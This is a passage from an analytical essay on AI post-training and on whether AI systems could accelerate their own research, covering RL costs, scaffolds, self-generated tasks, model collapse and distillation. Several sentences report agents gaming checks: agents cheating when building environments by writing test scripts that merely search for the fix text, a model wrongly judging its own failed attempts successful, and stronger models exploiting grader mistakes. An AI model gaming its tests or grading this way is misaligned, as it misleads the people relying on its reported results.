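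Long tasks can make RL slow no matter how many chips a company has. If training alternates with generating answers, each training step can't start until the slowest attempt in its batch finishes, as a talk at the AI Engineer conference explains. If a run has 1,000 steps and each attempt takes 93 minutes (the median for software engineering in Microsoft's figures), the attempts alone would take 65 days. Developers can overlap the two stages by training the model on attempts made by a slightly older version of itself. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when the attempts were at most eight steps old. With that much overlap, the wait could fall to about 8 days at best.

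Many recent rounds also consist of several runs. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train specialists in six fields, then distilled them into a single model and trained that model with more RL. Interconnects describes a similar pattern across the leading models of 2026. A company with enough chips can train the specialists at the same time, so the extra runs add more to the cost of a round than to its duration.

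Lambert lists other resource demands that don't show up in small experiments. Longer attempts need more memory, and tasks that a program can't check need another language model as a grader. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

### When it is still cheap and fast

In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (November 2026), Lambert argues that complete frontier post-training is rapidly moving out of reach for most researchers, much as pretraining had by early 2023. He dates the change to the previous 18 months, when post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of frontier progress. Lambert believes funding could solve the problem, and he has an interest in saying so because he runs a non-profit that does post-training research, but the growth in spending supports him.

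Feuer describes similar obstacles from inside an open project, Marin. Free RL software is immature, and there is little good public data for RL. Some better-funded newcomers buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams. Marin relied on public tools and data, and by its own evaluation its latest model is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

A small team can still improve a model quickly in one field. It needs an existing base model, tasks that a program can grade in minutes, and preferably a stronger model to learn from, as Microsoft had for Phi-4-reasoning. The prompting and tool changes in the 2023 survey also still cost little to make. Cursor, which has far more money, has advertised a new checkpoint of its programming model every five hours, but each checkpoint is a small update to a model that had already gone through a long and expensive round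 of RL.

Advancing the best models across many fields is now expensive and slow because it takes long tasks, many specialists and a large share of the chips. Skipping pretraining would free only the 7% or so of compute that it still uses at OpenAI and Anthropic. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer would have to get more from each chip-hour, which is possible to some extent. Ettinger and colleagues made their RL training about four times faster with better algorithms and engineering.

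## How much do scaffolds and longer thinking add?

Better scaffolds and extra inference-time compute improve an AI system without any training. Scaffolds tailored to one kind of work have added 20 to 35 points on some benchmarks, but swapping one good general-purpose scaffold for another often changes the cost more than the score. Extra compute helps most when something can check the result, but it uses chips that could otherwise run more AI researchers or more experiments.

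### What a scaffold does during a long task

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, general instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text, which the scaffold reads as either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

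The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the conversation each time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how many tokens this uses in three coding scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while the minimal mini-SWE-agent sends 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took about 104 steps on a hard task, so these alone came to 1.7 million tokens. Providers charge much less, however, for text the model has already processed.

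When a conversation outgrows the context window (the most text the model can read at once), Claude Code condenses the older parts. mini-SWE-agent doesn't, and in one run with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts ended because the conversation no longer fitted. Most of these attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so condensing the conversation might not have helped.

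A scaffold can also divide a job among several copies of the model, each with its own conversation. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of ten copies that shared a forum for posting notes. Teams did worse when one copy acted as manager and assigned the work.

A scaffold can make the model check its work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task for all three models it compared. Testing may not have caused all of this increase, because an agent with a nearly working fix has more reason to test it.

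### One long attempt or many short ones

A developer can use inference-time compute serially, on one long attempt in which the model can correct its mistakes, or in parallel, on several independent attempts.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. 50 independent attempts then contain at least one right answer 92% of the time (pass@50 = 1 − 0.95^50). But on average they contain 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones, so picking one at random succeeds only 5% of the time. A perfect checker would raise that to 92%. A checker that misjudges one answer in ten would pass about 2.25 right answers and 4.75 wrong ones, and picking at random from those succeeds 32% of the time.

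Experiments show a similar loss. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a model with about a billion weights that answered 21% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly with one attempt at each. With 32 attempts per question, selecting answers with a perfect checker raised this to 77%, and using a checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped raised it to 53%. Taking the most common of the 32 answers, which needs no checker, gave 46%.

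Using another model as the checker recovers part of the gain. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had Qwen3.5-9B make 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks. The model succeeded in 42% of attempts, and always picking a successful attempt when there was one would have raised that to 85%. When Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts, the success rate rose to 54%, and when the stronger GLM-5.2 judged the same attempts, it rose to 65%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. The judges only read records of the attempts, and they might have done better if they could have run tests.

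Even a perfect checker brings diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ a_N

where a_N is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds less than the one before. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Fifty independent agents already achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved.

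Sharing notes worked better than adding more independent attempts. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52 on average, the best of ten independent agents scored 69, and a team of ten sharing notes scored 79. But teams also stopped improving as they grew. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. Increasing an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score on the machine-learning task by less than a point. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less from teamwork on tasks that were already easy for it.

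### How scores rise with thinking time

Most current reasoning models have a setting for how much they think. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and took about 2.5 times as many output tokens, according to *Exstill* (2026).

The highest effort settings often add little. *GIM* (2026) measured the gain from each step up in effort. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, going from low to medium effort raises that chance to roughly 60% for spatial problems and 54% for problems with many constraints. For GPT-5.4 Pro, going from high to extra-high effort would raise it to only 50.3%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found cases where maximum effort lowered accuracy, including GPT-5.2 on competition programming.

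The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested much larger token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). It counted every token the model read or wrote and let the model submit answers repeatedly. It also calculated the effect of splitting the largest budget among ten shorter attempts and having a perfect checker pick the best one.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain, in points | Further gain from ten shorter attempts |
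|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The gains in programming were small partly because the budgets were already large. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Gains also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't.

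Newer models gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones, even if the best of the ten was always picked, though AISI used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

Larger budgets helped much more on hacking tasks. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled humans longer, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Some of the gain therefore comes from letting the agent finish, rather than from thinking harder about each step.

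Longer thinking can also replace some pretraining, but it takes many more tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the best models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on PhD-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million inference tokens, 14 times as many as models trained with about 10^25. In every half-year period studied, scores leveled off as models used more tokens, although newer models could usually use more before that happened.

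### Changing only the scaffold

The company Poetiq reports that an optimised harness raised Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 78.6% to 90.9% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems. If so, the harness removed more than half of the model's failures. Poetiq is reporting on its own product, but similar differences appear elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

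Comparisons like these can overstate what a scaffold contributes. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when the researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal software and 73.4% when they connected it fully. In another study, an unchanged agent's scores differed by up to 6 points across ten runs.

Liu and Han ran seven models on real software repairs in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then repeated runs with nothing changed to account for chance variation. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result on 13% of tasks (the median across comparisons). Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was best for every model. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average.

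Scores did differ for some combinations of scaffold and model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, probably in part because it didn't let the model continue replies that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

Costs sometimes differed much more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable improvement in the success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* likewise found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in the Pi scaffold.

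Better models may also depend less on the choice of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores for software repair. Scores across different scaffolds ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

These results don't rule out large gains like Poetiq's. Liu and Han compared mature, general-purpose products on work for which developers train their models heavily. A scaffold built for one unfamiliar kind of work has more to add. *StarHarness* (2026) describes an automated search that used GPT-5.4 to develop scaffolds for business and IT tasks, then reused them unchanged with GPT-5.5:

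| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the scaffold | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with the same scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 40.0% | 75.0% | 50.8% | 78.7% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 23.3% | 43.7% | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| AutomationBench | 57.1% | 83.2% | 59.6% | 84.9% |

GPT-5.4 with the scaffold beat GPT-5.5 without it on all three benchmarks. These are the developers' own results on the full benchmarks, which may include tasks they used in the search.

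### Does a scaffold help the next model?

StarHarness still helped GPT-5.5, but less than it had helped GPT-5.4. The gain fell from 35 points to 28 on ITBench and from 20 to 11 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where GPT-5.5 also ran at a higher effort setting.

Other attempts to reuse scaffolds have had mixed results. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised six other models' scores by about 10 points on average, but the test set had only 18 tasks, so 10 points is about two tasks. In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash added only 2.6 and 1.1 points to Claude Opus 4.8's scores on two sets of tasks. In *VERSE* (2026), ten scaffolds developed for a small model gave a different model almost no benefit on average.

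*VERSE* suggests an explanation. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in commands, still helped the new model, while fixes for habits specific to one model didn't. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that weaker models benefited more from scaffolding, and that extra rules sometimes disrupted a strong model's correct behaviour.

A scaffold can also fit its test tasks too closely. *TransHarness* (2026) moved one automatically developed scaffold to a new benchmark, where it gained 12.7 points from newly solved tasks but lost 16.8 from tasks the original scaffold had solved.

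Anthropic has had to revise its own scaffolds as its models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company added resets that cleared the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses these resets as an example of how a scaffold's assumptions can become outdated. When the company tried the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, it found that the assumption behind the resets no longer held.

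Training can make a scaffold's methods unnecessary. Developers once had to prompt models to reason step by step, but reasoning models now do so by default. Training on tool use seems to have had a similar effect. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test, removed its command line in another, and used a year-old version of the scaffold in a third. In each test, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved was within one of its usual result.

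But training can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. In *CoTrace* (2026), a base model solved 34.7% of a set of software repairs in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. After supervised fine-tuning with a different scaffold, it solved 35.0% in that scaffold but only 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Changing the scaffold later could therefore require retraining the model.

### Thinking, copies and experiments compete for chips

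With a fixed stock of chips, a developer can run fewer tasks if the model thinks longer on each one. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 1,000 tasks at the lower effort setting. At the success rates above, the model solves 671 of them. At the higher setting, the same chips can run only 400 tasks, and the model solves 305. The higher setting makes sense if the developer needs an answer to a particular difficult problem, or if wrong answers are harmful and hard to detect.

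With a reliable checker, the developer can run every task at low effort, then rerun only the 33% that fail, this time at high effort. This solves at least as many tasks as using high effort throughout, and costs about 1.8 times as much as low effort alone, compared with 2.5 times for high effort throughout.

In AI research, experiments need chips too. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten AI agents six days to train models. They used $1,050 of API calls and 6,905 GPU-hours, which would cost about $13,800 at $2 an hour. If the API bill covers the agents' own thinking, doubling it would raise the total cost by about 7%, and would pay for itself if better planning saved more than $1,050 in experiments. In research on scaffolds, though, inference accounts for most of the cost, because testing a scaffold means running the agent many times.

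Longer tasks don't necessarily make AI labour more expensive per unit of work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes using more compute because a task is larger from using more compute relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. In AISI's data, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so tokens per hour of human work stay the same or fall.

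Ord argues that RL helps mainly by letting models benefit from longer outputs, which would make each improvement more expensive to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls by a median of 73-fold a year, though the estimate is very uncertain.

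A software feedback loop that kept the same base model and chips could get only part of that saving, because some of it comes from better chips and newly pretrained smaller models. The loop could still use quantization, shorter reasoning and cheaper scaffolds. For GLM-5.3-Flash, switching from Claude Code to OpenCode would let a developer solve about three times as many software tasks for the same money.

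## Can models produce their own tasks and training data?

A feedback loop that kept the same base model would need a steady supply of new training tasks, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves. Models already write many of their own tasks, especially in programming, where they can start from human-written software and a program can check the result. Researchers disagree about whether models could keep doing this once they had learned what they can from human work.

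### Building an environment

Developers build RL environments around copies of software projects, spreadsheet programs or websites. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a copy of Airbnb's website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Such a copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

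Coding environments are the easiest to make in bulk, because public code comes with most of the parts. When programmers fix a bug on GitHub, they submit a pull request (a proposed change), often with a link to the bug report and new tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe how Alibaba turned pull requests into environments:

1. A language model separates the tests from the fix. It discards pull requests that have no tests.
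2. An agent installs the software that the project needs and writes a script to test the code.
3. The agent runs the script on the code before and after the fix. The script must fail before and pass after, or the agent tries again.
4. A model inspects the script and rejects it if it only searches the code for the text of the fix, without running anything.

Repeated attempts in step 3 raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a test sample. Step 4 matters because agents also cheat when they build environments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions for 85% of 320 pull requests, but only 78% also passed the inspection. Chen and colleagues produced 807,693 environments from 33 million pull requests. Some still have vague instructions, or tests that don't match them.

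A task must also have the right difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.98^64). If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so a person may need to solve it before the developer can trust it. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so a set of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves.

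### Cost and supply

Barber and Denain collected these prices, including an estimate by SemiAnalysis for simple websites:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product, such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex programming task | up to $20,000, but rarely |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. However, developers can spread the cost over several models. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, and SemiAnalysis says developers reuse such copies for later models.

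High task prices can make sense because training on a task is expensive too. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. Five runs would cost $2,400 in compute, so a company that bought a poor task for $100 would waste far more than it saved. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks. The compute cost is proportional to the number of attempts, so with 16 per task, as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the five runs would cost $600.

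They predicted that developers would turn away from mass-produced tasks towards carefully made ones. Spending on expert work has grown. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that the start-up Plato pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, and that another company, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for building environments.

Money doesn't remove every limit on supply. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for leading AI developers, says there are too few top experts in fields such as security testing. But one founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that experts are fairly easy to find, and that managing them and checking their work is hard. If the founder is right, AI systems could relieve much of the shortage by taking over the checking.

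### When models write the tasks

Models can also invent environments without starting from a real project. An agent built 1,827 of them for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, and *SynthTools* (2025) provides 6,800 environments with almost 80,000 tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) assumes a large pool of environments is available and focuses on teaching models to recover from mistakes.

The number of environments is a poor measure of their quality. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found a workable route to completion for only 48.6% of tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments. A model can't learn much from failing the others. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) avoids unsolvable tasks by having a model write a solution with each task and keeping only tasks whose solutions pass the tests. But a solvable task may still be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that tasks written in one go often have complicated wording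 but can be solved by models no better than the one that wrote them.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the fullest account of a company using such tasks at scale. DeepSeek trained its model to write better tasks by rewarding it for difficult tasks without serious flaws. For programming, one agent chooses a starting point in a real project and decides what to test, and another builds the environment and removes any traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task while an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes the problems before the next inspection.

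DeepSeek kept its training methods essentially unchanged and credits better data and environments with essentially all of its post-training gains. The base model was new too, so the improvement over DeepSeek's earlier models can't confirm this. DeepSeek also relied on human work to create the tasks, drawing on GitHub projects and records of employees and partner companies using its models. The finished model still trailed larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, though its smaller size may be part of the reason.

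### Self-training, from STaR to R-Zero

Besides tasks, models can produce the answers they are trained on. The model generates answers, the answers are checked, and the model is retrained on the good ones. This cycle goes back to STaR, which researchers at Stanford and Google published in 2022. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning they had kept, used the fine-tuned model to write new reasoning, and repeated the process.

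A model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions after training with STaR, compared with 60% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. However, people had written the questions and the answers.

Two methods from 2025 had models write the questions as well. In Absolute Zero, one model sets and solves puzzles about short programs. For example, the model may have to work out a program's output from its input, or find an input that produces a given output. A computer runs each program to check that the puzzle is valid and the answer is correct. The developers used no outside problems, and reported that a 7-billion-weight coding model gained 5 points on programming benchmarks and 15 on mathematics. But the base model had already learned from a lot of human-written code and mathematics.

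R-Zero makes two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers them. No one supplies the answers, so the solver tries each problem several times and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of its attempts agree with that answer, the challenger's main reward is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|

which is highest when half of them agree. The challenger therefore learns to write problems that the solver finds hard but not hopeless. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, reports that a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning.

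But R-Zero's labels, the answers it treats as correct, got worse from round to round. Its developers checked them with GPT-4o and estimated that 79% were right in the first round and 63% in the third. The challenger was writing harder problems, on which the most common answer is more often wrong, so training reinforced more wrong answers. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes that performance also fell after several rounds. Absolute Zero doesn't have this weakness, because a computer runs a hard program as reliably as an easy one, but Absolute Zero can only set problems that a program can check.

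### Model collapse

If each generation of a model learns only from the previous generation's output, the output becomes less varied and eventually useless. Researchers call this model collapse. Suppose one of 100 training sentences mentions a rare bird, and a model learns to mention it in exactly 1% of its sentences. If the model writes 100 new sentences, the chance that none mentions the bird is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences would never mention the bird, and neither would any later generation.

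In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that small language models can get worse at predicting real text when they are trained on earlier models' output. They fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement training set for the next generation, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

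Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the existing pool. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that the error after n generations is n times the first generation's error if the data is replaced. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

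1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool, so its errors matter less. Their experiments with small language models agreed, with no collapse when the data accumulated. But accumulation has a cost that matters on a fixed stock of chips. After ten equal batches, the pool is ten times as large, so training on all of it takes ten times as much compute.

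A checker makes a bigger difference, because it adds information that the model's output didn't contain. If 20% of a model's answers are right, a checker that misjudges one answer in ten accepts a set that is 69% right. If the next model is right 69% of the time, the same checker would produce a training set that is 95% right. R-Zero's voting adds much less information, because the votes come from the model being trained. Even with a perfect checker, a model trained only on correct answers may stop using rare methods, much as RL can make a model favor a few familiar solutions.

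### Davidson's case that data won't stop the loop

In September 2026, Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that a data shortage would slow a software feedback loop but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. He considers three possible shortages.

A company may need more data of a kind it already has. Davidson doesn't expect this to matter much, because progress in software means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. He concedes that some new methods help only in larger training runs, and that the need for such runs could well block a loop, but he counts this as a shortage of compute.

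Quality is a more serious problem. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Such methods can raise data quality only to what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data a company can easily get from experts or existing human work. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. He expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

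The remaining shortage is in coverage, meaning that the data lacks some knowledge or skills entirely. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. If AI systems invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough because current models need far more examples than people do. The systems could then fall back below human level at research that used their own invention. Davidson calls this handicap the paradigm tax. Developers could overcome it by having models write many examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer.

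Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. He is less confident about the period before it starts. If skills learned through RL don't carry over well to new tasks, developers may need to build environments for most parts of AI research before AI systems can take over the research.

### The sceptics' case

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that, more fundamentally, a model needs practice to become good at something, and for most work it has nothing to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Programming is an exception because the code is the work itself. Even a perfectly efficient learner couldn't make up for the missing data.

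Reed thinks simulations can't easily fill the gap, because AI systems in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulation rewarded the right things. They could keep raising their test scores without getting better at the work. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. In business, some of the information doesn't exist until customers choose what to buy.

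Davidson answers that learning methods transfer much better than trained models. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can be used to train a network for either game. AI systems could develop an efficient learning method on digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and later apply it to real jobs with little data. Reed doubts that AI systems could recognise a good general learning method without testing it on varied real problems.

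Most of Reed's examples concern work outside AI research, so a loop could accelerate inside an AI company even if he is right about them. AI research takes place at the company, where AI systems can study their failures and build tasks to correct them. But Reed told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow AI research too. That research includes choosing promising experiments, coordinating projects and running huge computing clusters, and much of the knowledge it requires is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. He thinks that recording experts at work would take months and that the first attempt to learn from the recordings would probably fail.

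A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the related objection that a loop may not be able to accelerate until AI systems learn from about as few examples as people do, because good judgement about which experiments to run has to keep up with a changing field. Davidson expects AI systems to match human researchers while still needing more examples, because they can compensate by working faster and in greater numbers.

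### Does an equal handicap leave acceleration intact?

Davidson illustrates his main argument with a loop that takes 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each stage 50% longer, they take 6 and 1.5 months. The second stage still takes a quarter as long as the first, so progress speeds up by the same factor.

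The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap lengthens every stage by the same factor. The table shows a loop with weaker acceleration, in which each stage would take 20% less time than the one before if there were no handicap.

| Effect of the data shortage | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Every stage takes 50% longer | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
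| Stages take 50% longer from the second on | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| The first takes 50% longer, and the multiplier grows by 30% per stage | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Every stage takes an extra month | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

If the shortage begins partway through, as when data reaches the human-quality ceiling, progress slows once and then accelerates again. This is what Davidson expects. A shortage that keeps getting worse can stop the acceleration. If each stage would otherwise take q times as long as the last, and the shortage multiplies the length of each stage by a factor that itself grows g times per stage, the loop accelerates only if g × q is less than 1. In Davidson's example q is 0.25, so the factor would have to grow fourfold per stage to stop the acceleration. In the table q is 0.8, so growth of 25% per stage is enough. A fixed delay, such as a month to collect real-world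 data, still allows acceleration, but no stage can be shorter than the delay.

The handicap could grow for several reasons. R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its problems became harder, a small example of data quality declining from one stage to the next. Each further task is also becoming more expensive to solve, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. The paradigm tax might rise as well, because one new technique could build on another that people had also never written about.

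It could also shrink, because a training method that learns from fewer examples would make every later technique easier to master, and the loop could keep using that method. Davidson adds that if data gradually becomes harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling, past progress already includes some of the slowdown, and acceleration could even be stronger above the ceiling. He also notes that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

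The equal-handicap assumption is most plausible where a check stays reliable as problems get harder, as it does in Absolute Zero. It is much less certain for research judgement, where nobody has an equally reliable grader. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring how much of AI software progress comes from data. A developer could do this by improving its training methods while keeping the data fixed, then doing the reverse.

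## What carries over when the base model is replaced?

When a company replaces its base model, it can keep the tasks, graders, data and software it used to post-train the old one. It usually can't keep the changes that post-training made to the old model's weights, so it has to repeat the post-training. How much the company loses depends on how useful the old materials still are and whether it can train the new model on the old one's outputs.

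### What stays and what has to be redone

DeepSeek replaced its base model when it moved from V3.2 to V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company kept most of its post-training procedure, used similar settings for RL and extended the same training software. But it trained its specialist models again on the new base, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. It then distilled more than ten of them into one model, a step that replaced the last round of RL in the old procedure.

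| What the developer has | After a change of base model |
|---|---|
| Tasks and environments | still work, though some may now be too easy |
| Graders that run a program | still work |
| Graders that are themselves models | still run, but a stronger model may learn to exploit their mistakes |
| Worked examples | any model can learn from them, but the new one might write better ones |
| Training software and know-how | mostly reusable |
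| Weight changes | usually lost |

A weight change adjusts billions of particular numbers in a network. In a newly pretrained network those numbers have different functions, and in a network of a different size many of them don't exist. Training tasks aren't tied to one model in this way. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used RL to train an Nvidia model on five sets of expert-built tasks, and stored what it learned from each set in a separate adapter, a small group of extra weights. Another model could be trained on the same tasks, but it would need new adapters.

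Some graders carry over only in part. V4 uses written criteria to grade its own attempts at tasks that a program can't check. The criteria carry over to the next model, but the grader changes with the weights.

DeepSeek discarded weight changes even when the base model stayed the same. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that R1's largest fine-tuning stage started afresh from DeepSeek-V3-Base, although DeepSeek had already trained an earlier version with RL. DeepSeek kept that version's correct answers as training data. R1-Zero's RL had taken 101,000 GPU-hours. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 and training R1 took 41,000. Because it had saved the earlier results as text, DeepSeek got a slightly better score on the 2024 AIME (79.8% instead of 77.9%) with less than half the compute of R1-Zero's RL.

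### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a student model imitates text written by a teacher model. The teacher answers many questions, the developer throws out the wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining answers token by token. Because only text passes between them, the two models can have different sizes, designs and makers. But the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a student's errors build up as it writes, leading to situations that the teacher's text doesn't cover.

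Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information than training on the teacher's text. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 35%. Its text contains only the word it sampled, while its probabilities show that both were reasonable. The developer has to be able to run the teacher to use this method, and the two models normally need the same tokenizer.

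On-policy distillation applies the teacher's probabilities to the student's own attempts:

1. The student attempts a task.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
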